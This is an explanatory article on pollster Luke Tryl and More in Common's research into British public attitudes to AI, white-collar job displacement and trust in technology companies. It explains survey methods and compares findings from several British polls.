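# Luke Tryl on British public fears about AI, jobs and economic disruption

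## Who Luke Tryl is and how More in Common studies opinion

Luke Tryl is a British opinion researcher and political commentator. He is the UK executive director of More in Common, a think tank and research agency that polls the British public and runs focus groups, which are guided discussions among a few people. Most of his work concerns elections, parties and what he calls the social contract, which is the expectation that hard work and following the rules will be rewarded and that people can rely on public services. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of his work, but in 2026 he connected it to the social contract. He said AI's first effects looked likely to fall mainly on white-collar jobs, at a time when many young graduates already felt that the contract had failed them.

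Tryl came to opinion research from government. He was a special adviser, a political appointee who works for a minister, to the Conservative education secretary Nicky Morgan when David Cameron was prime minister. He was later director of strategy at Ofsted, the education inspectorate. His More in Common staff page, *Luke Tryl*, credits him with work on immigration, climate change, gender identity and mental health, and with building up the agency's in-house polling. He appears often on programmes such as Radio 4's *Today* and writes for newspapers and magazines of both left and right. His expertise is in what people think and how they talk about it, not in labour markets or machine learning.

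More in Common began in the aftermath of the murder of the Labour MP Jo Cox in 2016. It describes itself as a non-profit research agency, and it sells weekly polling, focus groups and consultancy to charities, companies and campaigns. Its mission is to narrow the gap between leaders and the public and to find common ground on divisive issues. Tryl shares that mission. In Public Finance's interview *Poll Positions* (2026), he blamed much of what has gone wrong in Britain on powerful people who had not taken the time to listen, and he described himself as a "conduit" between them and the public. He also rejected the charge that polling encourages short-term politics, arguing that leaders who understand opinion early can build bigger coalitions for change. In line with this, one of his first questions about AI is how to bring the public into the conversation sooner.

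### What polls and focus groups can show

Polls rely on the mathematics of random samples. If half of all voters favour something and a pollster picks a thousand people at random, there is a 95% chance that support in the sample will be between 47% and 53%. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2022) gives this example. More in Common belongs to the council, an association of polling companies whose members commit to publishing their tables and methods. The council says that membership is not a quality mark.

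Very few polls pick people truly at random. Most internet polls draw on a panel of people who have already agreed to answer questions. More in Common typically gets 2,000 to 3,000 respondents for an online poll, then weights the answers by age, gender, region, education, ethnicity and past vote, so that people from under-represented groups count for more and people from over-represented groups count for less. More in Common explained in 2024 that a pollster can't weight on everything, because each added variable makes the weighting less efficient, and that different companies make this trade-off differently.

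None of those weights accounts for how comfortable people are with technology. If members of online panels are more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and education, the weighting will not correct for it, and that difference could affect their answers about AI. Verian (2026), another polling company, used a more expensive method for a poll on AI. Its panel is open only to people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's database, and Verian believes this ordinarily gives better data than a panel that any adult can join.

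Elections show how accurate voting polls were, but they don't test poll questions about whether AI will take people's jobs. From the record of past voting polls, the British Polling Council derived a standard warning that there is a nine in ten chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of a poll's estimate. If random sampling were the only source of error, the range for a poll of 2,000 people would be about 2 points at the same level of confidence, so real polls have been roughly twice as uncertain as sampling alone would make them.

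A differently worded question might also have produced a different result. Results depend, too, on how pollsters treat "don't know" answers. The council gives the example of a poll in which 60% of those with a view agree, but 30% of the sample have no view. Only 42% of the whole sample agree, so a headline claiming a majority would be wrong. This matters for polls about AI, which many people have barely used.

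Focus groups can capture reasoning that a tick-box survey would probably miss. In one that More in Common ran in Merthyr Tydfil, a former mining town in south Wales, a woman named Julia said, "The pits closed, then the town closed." She compared what followed to a set of dominoes, with economic damage spreading from one employer to a whole place. Her remark doesn't show how many people in Merthyr agree with her. For numbers, the researchers went back to polling and found that Welsh people with a family history in coal were 11 percentage points more likely than others to belong to the group most inclined to tear the system down.

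Tryl spends much of his time in these discussions. When Public Finance met him, he had run one the night before and had another to chair later that day. When he talks about "the people I speak to", he is drawing on this sort of evidence, which can't be turned into a percentage.

### How More in Common built the Seven Segments

The group in that Welsh finding is one of the Seven Segments into which More in Common divides the British public, based on values and outlook instead of party or class. The agency introduced the segments in *Shattered Britain* (2025), a long study in which most respondents thought the country was on the wrong track. Tryl was one of its four principal authors. The agency has since used the segments routinely. *Britain talks trust in science* (2026), a study of public confidence in scientists that the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, commissioned, also uses them.

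More in Common built its segments from a poll of 13,464 adults in Great Britain, conducted from 14 March to 7 April 2025 (More in Common, 2025, method chapter). The researchers scored each respondent on many scales. Some are familiar from political science, such as economic left against right and authoritarian against libertarian. Others come from psychology and measure how much weight a person gives to care, loyalty, authority, autonomy, equality and purity, or infer their attitude to authority from their views on raising children. Further scales cover trust in institutions, belief in individual responsibility, susceptibility to conspiracy theories, populist leanings, views on free speech and multiculturalism, the value people place on compromise, whether they think the country's problems have simple solutions, and "need for chaos", the urge to bring the existing order down.

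Many of these scores overlap. For instance, people with populist leanings often have little trust in institutions. The first step, principal component analysis, replaces the scores with a smaller number of combined ones that preserve most of the variation between people. Each respondent then becomes a point in a space with one axis for each combined score.

The second step, k-means clustering, sorts the points into groups. The usual procedure starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to find groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$, with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, that make this sum as small as possible:

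$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is one person's position and $k$ is seven. Finally, the researchers used gradient boosting to produce a classifier, which predicts the group a person belongs to. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Presumably this lets the agency report results by segment in later polls without repeating the whole exercise.

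The output looks like this.

| Segment | Share of population | General outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Activists | 12% | Politically engaged and globally minded; social justice comes first, and mainstream parties increasingly disappoint them |
| Incrementalist Left | 21% | Left of centre and community-minded; they trust experts and prefer gradual reform |
| Established Liberals | 9% | Prosperous and confident; they think the system broadly works |
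| Sceptical Scrollers | 10% | At home online; they have lost faith in institutions and look for the truth elsewhere |
| Rooted Patriots | 20% | Patriotic and worried about community decline; they feel that elites overlook them but don't want to overthrow the system |
| Traditional Conservatives | 8% | Respectful of authority and tradition; they believe in individual responsibility and are wary of many kinds of change |
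| Dissenting Disruptors | 20% | Frustrated and distrustful; they want dramatic change and strong leadership |

More in Common did not use age, class or income to sort people into segments, but the segments do differ demographically. For example, 46% of Sceptical Scrollers are under 35, and 30% of Traditional Conservatives are over 75. The study excludes Northern Ireland because More in Common judged that a UK-wide scheme would not fully capture the politics of unionism and nationalism there. The researchers also held separate focus groups for each segment, mostly over Zoom.

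The seven segments are not necessarily natural groups, because the k-means method returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, even when the data have no clear divisions. People near a boundary may have more in common with their neighbours across it than with the typical member of their own group. The researchers used no questions about technology to sort people, so a difference between segments over the usefulness of AI is a real finding. But they did use trust in institutions, so if Dissenting Disruptors turn out to distrust whoever is in charge of a new technology, that result follows partly from how the researchers defined the group.

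Small segments also make for shaky numbers. Take a poll of 2,000 people. Traditional Conservatives, at 8% of the population, would supply about 160 of them. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error on a share $p$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If half of those 160 say that AI worries them, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. For the full 2,000, the margin is about 2 points. Comparisons between segments are even less precise. Established Liberals would supply about 180 people, and a gap of less than roughly 11 points between the two groups could reasonably be due to chance. These estimates assume simple random sampling, but online panels and weighting add uncertainty that the formula doesn't include.

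The general portraits in the table are more reliable than a segment's view on a single question from an ordinary weekly poll, because 8% of the original 13,464 people is more than a thousand.

### What is on record about AI

Tryl's own words on AI come mainly from the Public Finance interview, which was published on 1 June 2026 but took place before that May's local elections. The interview, held ahead of a conference talk he was due to give, was about the future of the welfare state, and AI came up only in passing. He named AI, an ageing population and the commitment to reduce migration as reasons to rethink how the state works. He made his remark about white-collar jobs at the end of an answer about disillusioned graduates. A sidebar of short quotations includes three sentences from him on avoiding the mistakes of earlier technological change and de-industrialisation. He cited no poll or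 study for any of this. His point about white-collar jobs is a judgement about the economy that polling could not settle, because polls can measure how many people fear for their jobs but not how many will lose them.

The agency's fullest published account of the subject is a web page, More in Common's *Britons’ attitudes towards technology*, which covers trust in technology, priorities for government and the outlook of each segment. It gives no author, publication date, sample size or fieldwork dates, basic details that the British Polling Council wants in any report of a poll. The page can't be older than the Seven Segments, which it uses. It also mentions a recent backlash over the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful internet content about which the agency ran a poll in August 2025, so a reasonable guess for its date is the second half of 2025. The agency lists the page under More in Common's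 *The New Britain Project*, next to a study of maternity care for which it polled mothers on the New Britain Project's behalf, so the technology research may also have been a commission or a joint effort. In any case, the findings are More in Common's and not necessarily Tryl's own statements, although he directs its UK research.

More in Common has asked about AI in other polls. Its *Polling Tables* archive has an entry called "AI threat perception" from September 2026, one on the chatbot Grok from January 2026 and one on the genders of AI chatbots from August 2025. Two more entries are polls for Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. One surveyed workers in four countries in May and June 2026, and the other surveyed scientists in July and August. Who paid for a poll is one of the five questions that the British Polling Council tells journalists to ask, and Google DeepMind has an obvious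 interest in how workers feel about its products, although polling agencies normally have commercial clients and a client's money does not make a result wrong.

Beyond this, there is very little from Tryl himself on AI. The Spectator's *Luke Tryl* page lists his articles and podcast appearances, which cover elections, party leaders and government U-turns but not AI. The New Statesman's list is similar, with Tryl's *Grooming gangs, social cohesion and hard truths* alongside pieces on Reform UK, Labour's leadership and Britons' lack of appetite for Trump-style disruption. He is on air so often that he may well have said more about AI in an untranscribed radio or television discussion. But he has no known signed article or major speech on the subject, so the only evidence of his view is a few sentences in one interview.

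## Expected job losses and the threat to white-collar work

Tryl's few sentences on AI include an argument about who will lose from it. In the Public Finance interview, it runs roughly like this:

1. Disillusionment with the status quo used to be mainly blue-collar.
2. Young graduates in cities now share it.
3. AI looks likely to hit white-collar jobs hardest, at least at first.
4. So this displacement will differ from earlier ones.

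Tryl described graduates who expected never to pay off their student loans and couldn't get the graduate-level jobs they had counted on. His claim about AI is a hedged forecast.

Tryl seems to have meant that AI would add to the disillusionment graduates already felt; he did not say that AI had caused it. He called the result a "very interesting and different style of displacement" but did not explain the difference. Presumably he meant that the losers would be people who had followed the standard advice to study hard and get a professional job, and who, unlike miners and steelworkers, had been promised that a degree would protect them.

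Tryl also compared AI with de-industrialisation, the closure of mines, mills and factories that left many British towns without their main employers in the late twentieth century. He wanted to avoid "the mistakes we made with previous waves of technological change", and asked how to involve people in the conversation sooner and how to soften the harm if nobody can "put the genie back in the bottle". His questions suggest he thinks leaders consulted people too late and did too little for those who lost their livelihoods, though he didn't list the mistakes.

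Tryl's comparison with the pit closures is about how a country handles change. He did not predict that AI would eliminate office jobs the way the closures eliminated mining jobs, so he can consistently call the new displacement different and still want to learn from the old one.

### Expecting job losses, fearing them and suffering them

Headlines about AI and jobs often fail to distinguish between people who expect AI to destroy jobs across the country, those who fear for their own job, and those who have already lost one to AI. A plumber can expect mass unemployment among office workers and still feel quite safe in their own job. In recent British surveys, more than half of the public expect heavy losses nationally, between a quarter and two-fifths of workers fear for their own jobs, and a few per cent say they have lost one to AI.

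More in Common found that protecting people from job losses through automation ranks among the public's main priorities for technology, along with child safety online, fraud prevention, a more efficient NHS and job creation. People also felt that the government had made too little progress on this protection and given too much attention to developing "world-leading AI". The finding covers what people want from government rather than what they fear or expect. It fits best with worry about the country as a whole, since someone can want protection for their children or neighbours without feeling at risk. More in Common published no percentage for it, so it can't show how many people expect losses.

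King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers national expectations in more detail. For this study, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over from 16 to 22 April 2026, and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with at least 11 employees from 20 to 29 April. Three of the questions asked people to pick the statement closest to their view.

| Subject | Statement | Public | Employers |
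|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment" | 57% | 37% |
| | AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates | 17% | 49% |
| | Don't know | 26% | 14% |
| Speed | "AI will eliminate jobs so fast it will cause civil unrest" | 22% | 10% |
| | AI will eliminate jobs, but too slowly to cause civil unrest | 31% | 44% |
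| | New jobs will come fast enough for society to adapt without major disruption | 16% | 35% |
| | Don't know | 31% | 10% |
| Who gains | "The benefits will mainly go to wealthy investors and large companies" | 65% | 58% |
| | Mainly workers whose productivity improves | 6% | 17% |
| | Society as a whole, fairly | 7% | 18% |
| | Don't know | 22% | 7% |

The question about the number of jobs had no option for a modest net loss, so people who expected one had to choose between "far more" losses, no net loss and "don't know". This probably pushed some of them towards the gloomiest answer, so the 57% is better evidence of general pessimism than of a belief in mass unemployment. Even among people who gave a view, only a minority expected AI to cause civil unrest.

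Employers were more optimistic about jobs. Excluding "don't knows", 43% of them expected far more losses than gains, against 77% of the public. Employers may know more about what firms plan to do with AI, but they also stand to benefit from it, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Still, King's College London found that 63% of employers worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, compared with 69% of the public, and about half expected companies to spend their savings from AI on more AI instead of on hiring.

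The survey's contrast between the public and employers is also weaker than it looks, because the two groups were asked different questions. 47% of the public said that in five years' time AI would mainly be replacing workers in jobs generally, while 23% of employers said this about their own organisation. People are often more hopeful about what they know at first hand, and workers in the same survey showed this pattern too. While 69% of them worried about the wider economic impact of job losses, only 38% worried that AI would replace their own job.

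Britain's official statistics office, the ONS (2026), asked people in June whether AI could put their job at risk. Nearly half of those under 50 thought so, compared with 24% of people aged 50 to 69 and 4% of those aged 70 and over. The ONS asked everyone, including retired people, which helps to explain the low figure for the oldest group. Across all adults the share was about one in three, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026). The ONS randomly sampled people who had taken part in its earlier surveys, and 3,510 (40%) responded.

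Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) report in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* that 24% of British workers in a representative survey expected to lose out at work because of AI, 10% expected to gain, and about two-thirds expected neither. The answers correlated with experts' ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI, but they also varied with education, gender, age and employment sector. Two people in the same occupation might therefore expect opposite effects from AI, so a list of exposed occupations is a poor substitute for surveying workers.

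These figures for personal risk (24%, about 33% and 38%) are broadly compatible. Expecting to lose out is a stronger claim than thinking AI "could" put one's job at risk, and people can worry about something they consider unlikely. The surveys also covered different groups at different times, so the figures don't show a rising trend.

Far fewer people say they have already lost a job to AI. In May, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, put the share at 4% of workers (IPPR, 2026). Eastern Eye reported that 20% of workers said AI had improved their working lives, while 21% said it had made their jobs worse.

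IPPR did not name the survey in its announcement. It was probably Organise's *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), which has answer options with the same wording and a similar result on how many workers have no say over AI. Organise is an online platform where workers team up to improve their conditions. It surveyed 2,000 of its users in November 2025 and describes them as representative by characteristics including sector, gender and job level. But people who join such a platform may well have had worse experiences at work than others in similar jobs.

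If this was the source, the 4% is a rough figure. It also depends on people knowing why they lost their jobs, and some of Organise's respondents said managers were using AI to justify cuts. Britain has roughly 34 million people in work, so 4% would mean well over a million people. That would be surprising, because the Work Foundation noted that the evidence that AI is currently driving unemployment is inconclusive, although many of those people could have found other work since. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Jeffrey Dixon put job losses from AI at a similar level in an American poll, about 3% of a representative sample of 1,250 employed adults. In the same poll, 6% had moved into roles that AI created. The sample left out anyone still looking for work, so the true share who lost jobs to AI could be higher.

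Questions about lost jobs also miss people who were never hired. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 22% of employers (9% of small ones and 29% of large ones) said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. These are shares of firms, not jobs, and they combine redundancies with reduced hiring. When a firm drops its trainee scheme, no existing worker loses a job, but a graduate doesn't get one. This matters a lot for Tryl's argument because the graduates he described were complaining about jobs they couldn't get.

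### Whether AI hits white-collar jobs first

The public seems to share Tryl's view of which jobs AI threatens. When King's College London asked which workers were most at risk, 38% chose junior and entry-level staff in professional roles and 28% chose middle managers and experienced professionals. Only 22% chose routine manual workers, and 5% chose skilled manual workers such as plumbers. Graduates were also more likely than non-graduates to worry about their own jobs (45% to 34%). With 740 graduates and 457 non-graduates in the sample, this 11-point gap is larger than the roughly 6 points that chance alone could plausibly produce.

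People could all be getting the forecast from the same headlines, so none of this shows that it is right. King's found that 56% of the public thought AI was likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made that prediction in 2025 but has since become more optimistic about how jobs will adapt.

Some economic research supports Tryl. Bryan Seegmiller and colleagues used language models to analyse nearly 200 years of data on inventions and occupations. They found that as AI spreads through workplaces, relative demand for white-collar work falls and blue-collar jobs make up a larger share of employment, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?*. The number of office jobs need not fall, however, if the total workforce grows enough.

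IPPR's *Revealed*, an earlier study of 22,000 work tasks, estimated that AI could significantly transform or replace up to 70% of the tasks in computer-based jobs like project management, marketing and administration. That figure covers people who would keep their jobs but work differently, as well as those who would lose them. IPPR's much-quoted figure of eight million lost UK jobs is the top of a range of scenarios that also includes no job losses, as the think tank acknowledged in PoliticsHome.

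White-collar displacement should show up first in graduate recruitment, which has fallen sharply. King's College London noted that by June 2025 the job site Indeed had recorded a 33% drop in advertised graduate jobs in a year. The timing fits AI, but also other causes. Big Issue's *Is AI pushing jobless young graduates to the far right?* pointed to higher national insurance costs for employers and Donald Trump's tariffs. Only 10% of the public in the King's survey named AI as the main reason for the decline in entry-level vacancies.

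Akky, a Leicester graduate interviewed in the Big Issue article, had applied for more than 200 jobs in five months without success. She believed AI was taking early-career roles in finance and said she had lost faith in the economy and the government. She is the sort of person Tryl had in mind. In the King's survey, however, 78% of current students would still choose to do a degree, although 30% would pick a different subject. Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford, told Big Issue he doubted that AI had yet affected enough people's lives to produce a middle-class revolt. He added that frustrated would-be high earners tend to lash out at immigrants, or at people they think diversity schemes have favoured, rather than at technology.

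So Tryl's forecast about white-collar jobs is plausible, and he was sensible to hedge it. His point about disillusioned graduates doesn't depend on the forecast, because they were struggling to find work whatever the cause.

### Where the comparison with de-industrialisation holds

The comparison is weakest on geography. *The collar flip*, by the polling company Focaldata, ranked parliamentary constituencies using the government's analysis of exposure by job type. The five most exposed were all in London, and most are rich: Richmond Park, Hampstead and Highgate, Cities of London and Westminster, Battersea, and Wimbledon. Pit closures could ruin a whole town, as Julia described in Merthyr Tydfil. A management consultant in Wimbledon lives within reach of thousands of employers, although this helps less if they are all cutting the same kind of job.

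The places most exposed to AI aren't necessarily the most worried about it. More in Common gave Battersea as an example of a constituency that is hopeful about technology and Merthyr Tydfil as a wary one. Perhaps memories of the last economic upheaval affect people in Merthyr more than their exposure to AI does.

But a ranking of the most exposed constituencies is a poor guide to where job losses would do the most damage. White-collar work includes payroll, data entry and customer service as well as consultancy, and administrative workers across all sectors told Organise that their roles were changing rapidly. A town that replaced its factory with a call centre could lose its main employer a second time.

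The speed of job losses is harder to judge. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides expert views on AI and work into three groups. "The alarmed" think AI will replace much white-collar labour over roughly a decade, "the patient" expect gradual change over several decades or more, and "the excited" expect AI to create more opportunities than it removes. If the alarmed are right, many professions could shrink at once, leaving less time for retraining than there was during the decline of Britain's coal industry. That decline took decades nationally, though a single closure could end mining in a particular village. A gradual fall in hiring would be easier to absorb but also easier to ignore, because there would be no closures to draw attention to it.

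Education and savings should make this displacement easier for some workers to survive. A mid-career consultant may own a home, have savings and know people who are hiring. A degree also qualifies people for more jobs than twenty years of coal mining did. Recent graduates have the degree but not the savings or contacts, and many have student debt. Retraining may help them less than it once would have if the office jobs they would train for are also exposed to AI, so the usual assumption that educated workers will cope could be wrong.

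The comparison is strongest on consultation and support, the points Tryl used it to make. In Organise's survey, just over half of respondents said they found out about AI at work only after others had made the decisions. IPPR wants a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers and unions about it, and a levy to fund retraining and support. Those proposals closely match Tryl's two questions, although he did not endorse them in the interview. In the King's survey, 53% backed government-guaranteed retraining, and the same share backed paying for retraining with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

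More in Common found less agreement on who should control how new technology enters the workplace. A third of Britons think employers should have the most say, and a quarter would leave it to workers and trade unions. Neither arrangement would do much for graduates still applying for a first job. Miners could have been consulted through their union or at work, but graduates who don't have an employer yet will be harder to involve early.

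## Trust in technology companies and uneven optimism about AI

More in Common also looked at whom people trust with new technology in general, and large technology companies did badly. Tryl's few recorded remarks on AI don't cover this, so the evidence in this section comes from his agency and other pollsters.

People who distrust a technology company may doubt its motives, its ability to control its products, or the accuracy of what its AI systems tell them. Someone might believe that a chatbot's makers mean well and still double-check every answer. More in Common focused mainly on motives, looking at whom people trust to serve their best interests. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) covered confidence in AI companies' ability to stop people from using their models to hack confidential data. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust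 a specialised artificial intelligence* (2026) covered trust in the accuracy of a medical diagnosis made by AI.

### Whom people trust with new technology

More in Common's trust ranking places the NHS, scientists, schools and universities above the government, large technology companies and social media platforms. The NHS and most schools are part of the state, so people seem to separate the services they use from the politicians in charge. More in Common thinks the higher trust probably comes from seeing useful technology in familiar places like GP surgeries and classrooms. It gave no percentages, so the size of the gaps is unknown. Labour voters were more trusting of every institution and Reform UK supporters were less trusting, especially of universities, the EU and the communications regulator Ofcom.

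Trust in the NHS may not extend to the companies it works with. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* describes a December 2025 survey that asked people to choose between giving trusted researchers and companies anonymised NHS data to develop treatments and giving private companies no health records at all, even anonymised ones. Support for the two positions differed by only seven points.

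AI companies are unpopular, but not exceptionally so. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, from autumn 2026, found that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five were not fans. A June poll by YouGov (2026), which did not ask about AI companies, found that 57% had an unfavourable view of social media companies, 62% of water and energy suppliers, and 77% of tobacco companies. AI companies therefore seem to be about as unpopular as water and energy suppliers, though the comparison is rough because the polls were months apart and may have used different wording.

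Disliking a company is also different from distrusting its motives. More in Common found that Reform supporters are the least trusting, but in YouGov's June poll 46% of Reform voters had an unfavourable view of social media companies, compared with 74% of people who had voted Green in 2024.

Most people want the government to restrain AI companies but doubt that it can. In Diffusion's survey, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% would trust the companies to manage safety voluntarily. But 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. The 10% figure doesn't show whether people think the companies are unwilling or unable to make AI safe.

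Doubts about accuracy put people off using AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) draws on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults conducted in May and June 2025. When asked about barriers to using generative AI, 38% cited a lack of trust in its content, 32% cited privacy and 28% cited ethics.

### Optimism by place

More in Common sorts constituencies into four kinds, which differ on whether technology does more good than harm and whether it should spread further.

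| Kind of constituency | Does technology do good? | Should it spread further? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful futurists | Yes, more good than harm | Yes, as quickly as possible | Battersea, Birmingham Ladywood, Cambridge |
| Qualified optimists | Generally, but unsure of the benefits | Yes | Barrow and Furness, Bolton West, Halifax |
| Wait-and-see-ers | Yes, overall | Only once the benefits are clear | Ely and East Cambridgeshire, North Cotswolds, East Surrey |
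| The tech-wary | No, more harm than good | No | Merthyr Tydfil, North East Fife, Clacton |

People in Halifax want more of a technology they have doubts about, while people in East Surrey like technology but would still rather wait. Economic circumstances may partly explain the difference, if towns that have lost industry want investment of any kind and comfortable areas have less to gain from change. They can't be the whole explanation, because Merthyr Tydfil also lost its industry and people there are wary of technology.

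More broadly, optimism divides cities from the rest of the country. London is the most optimistic, while rural and post-industrial areas, along with most of Wales and Scotland, are more sceptical and more likely to think that change is happening too fast. Diffusion found a similar divide on AI specifically, with 30% of people in large urban areas excited about it, compared with 14% in rural areas. Economic decline is not the only source of wariness, since North East Fife includes the prosperous university town of St Andrews.

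These labels describe constituencies as a whole, so plenty of people in Battersea may still be wary. Great Britain has 632 constituencies, so a poll of 3,000 people would reach an average of about five people in each. More in Common doesn't explain its method, but when pollsters have so few responses per constituency, they usually use a statistical model that estimates how opinion varies with characteristics such as age and education, then applies the results to each constituency's population. If More in Common did this, Battersea's label partly reflects how many young graduates live there.

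### Optimism by segment

Among the Seven Segments, More in Common's groups based on values and outlook, people who are comfortable with technology don't always trust the people who run it. Established Liberals are comfortable with technology and also trust the people who run it. According to More in Common, they use AI at home and at work, want technology to spread as fast as possible, and would be happy for both government services and private companies to use more of it.

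Progressive Activists are the second most likely segment, after Established Liberals, to call themselves tech-savvy, but they have little trust in how the government and big business use technology. They are also much less likely than Established Liberals or the Incrementalist Left to use AI regularly for everyday tasks. Since they are confident users of other technology, their caution about AI is unlikely to come from a lack of skill.

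Dissenting Disruptors distrust the government, public services and private companies. They are particularly sceptical about child safety and lean towards preventing harm even if that slows progress. Their general distrust partly reflects how More in Common defined the group, but their distrust of public services is more informative because the public as a whole trusts those institutions most with new technology. A government that relied on the NHS's reputation to introduce AI would probably not win over this fifth of the population.

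The other segments differ in more than their enthusiasm for technology. The Incrementalist Left are generally keen to expand new technology. Rooted Patriots have no strong feelings about it but want easier public services, lower bills and protection from fraud. Sceptical Scrollers spend more time online than the average Briton, yet they are the most likely to say that technology often makes them feel lonely or isolated.

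More in Common describes Traditional Conservatives in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It lists them, in its description of Progressive Activists, among the segments with low trust in how the government and big business use technology. But its description of Traditional Conservatives calls them the segment most likely to trust large companies with new technology instead of the government or public services. Both could be true if they distrust companies and the state but prefer companies when forced to choose, though this can't be checked without percentages.

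### Accepting technology but not every use of AI

More in Common found that most people think technology has improved how they shop (65%), get their news (61%), and deal with bills and banking (60%). These questions were not about AI, and people who like online banking may still be wary of AI. For example, when the ONS asked in June 2026 how AI could harm people's lives, 81% said it makes it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake.

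Overall, people are much gloomier about AI than about technology. The ONS found that 13% of adults thought AI had more benefits than risks, 38% thought it had more risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Few thought the benefits were greater even though the ONS had first given them a broad definition of AI, which included familiar examples such as voice assistants, shopping recommendations and face recognition for unlocking phones.

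According to More in Common, the public is positive about AI that supports professionals, for instance by helping doctors make diagnoses or helping the military identify targets. It rejects AI that makes significant decisions about people or replaces people entirely, such as a system that is a patient's only source of medical advice or one that decides whether a drone should use lethal force.

The ONS results mostly fit this. When people chose from a list of tasks they would trust AI to do, only 4% picked government decision-making, 5% caregiving and 7% business decision-making. Customer service was the most popular choice at 27%, although using AI for this often means replacing a person. About a third (32%) wouldn't trust AI with any task.

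Answers about AI in medicine vary greatly with the wording of the question. No more than 29% of any age group told the ONS that they would trust AI with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions. This doesn't contradict More in Common's finding, because helping a doctor with a diagnosis is different from making one. In a 2022 Tony Blair Institute survey, cited in the institute's 2025 paper, 54% found it acceptable for AI to diagnose minor health problems and 49% found it acceptable for fatal diseases. Calling something acceptable is a lower bar than trusting it, and respondents may have assumed that a doctor would check the result.

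People's comfort with AI also depends on its purpose. The Tony Blair Institute found that 40% of adults were comfortable with AI that personalises training at work, but only 17% with AI that monitors employees, though both might use much the same data about the same workers.

### Who expects to benefit from AI

Young people are more likely than older people to expect AI to help them, but the ONS did not find that they view AI more positively overall.

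| Group | Agree that AI will benefit them |
|---|---|
| All adults | 36% |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 47% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 45% |
| Aged 50 to 69 | 28% |
| Aged 70 and over | 16% |
| Men | 41% |
| Women | 31% |

In the ONS survey, the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits did not differ between age groups. So a student may find AI useful for essays and still think it is bad for the country. Other polls do find a difference by age. In Diffusion's survey, 63% of people aged 18 to 24 were concerned about AI, rising to 78% of those aged 55 and over, with a dip among people in their late thirties and early forties. The ONS let people answer that risks and benefits were equal, and many did, which may have hidden some of the difference.

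Older people are more positive than younger people about some uses of AI. According to the ONS, those aged 70 and over were the most willing to trust AI with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions (29%, against 13% of people under 30). They use health services more, which may make faster diagnosis more attractive to them.

Women were more likely than men to tell the ONS that AI had more risks than benefits (42% to 34%). Men were just as likely as women to expect each of the harms the ONS listed, but more likely to expect some of the benefits, such as a higher income (10% to 4%) or better job prospects (11% to 7%). This suggests that the gap between the sexes has more to do with expected benefits than expected harms. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* similarly reports that 18% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity and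 44% disagreed.

Opinion of AI is getting more negative, but not many optimists seem to be changing their minds. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who told the ONS that AI would not benefit them rose from 14% to 27%. The share who thought it would benefit them barely moved, from 38% to 36%, while the share with no opinion fell from 47% to 37%. The simplest explanation is that undecided people have become sceptical. The ONS changed its definition of AI during this period, but about half of the rise in scepticism came after August 2025, with no further change to the definition.

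### Whether using AI makes people optimistic

People who use AI are more positive about it. The Tony Blair Institute found that 56% of workers who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, against 26% of those who used it at work every week. Users are also younger and better educated on average, so its researchers fitted a linear regression, which compares users with non-users who are otherwise similar. In simplified form it is

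$$P(\text{opportunity}) = \alpha + \beta W + \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_m x_m$$

Here $W$ is 1 for weekly users and 0 for everyone else, and the $x$ terms are characteristics such as age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. The institute reports that weekly users were 20 per cent more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society, which in this sort of model normally means a gap of 20 percentage points.

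The regression can't show whether using AI makes people more positive about it. People who like AI may be quicker to try it, and an unmeasured trait such as curiosity could lead people both to use AI and to like it. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that the relationship is "potentially circular", but elsewhere in the paper it goes further than its evidence by calling the relationship a self-reinforcing spiral and treating wider use as a way to build confidence. To test whether use builds confidence, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they started using AI, or give access to some people at random.

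Trends over time are mild evidence against the idea that using AI by itself makes people much more optimistic about it. In mid-2025, 23% of workers used generative AI weekly at work and 19% of adults used it regularly in their personal lives. By October 2026, half of Britons used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, although the questions differed. Yet opinion got worse, as both the ONS results and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* show. News about AI's dangers could have outweighed any reassurance from using it, since YouGov published that article after a week of prominent warnings.

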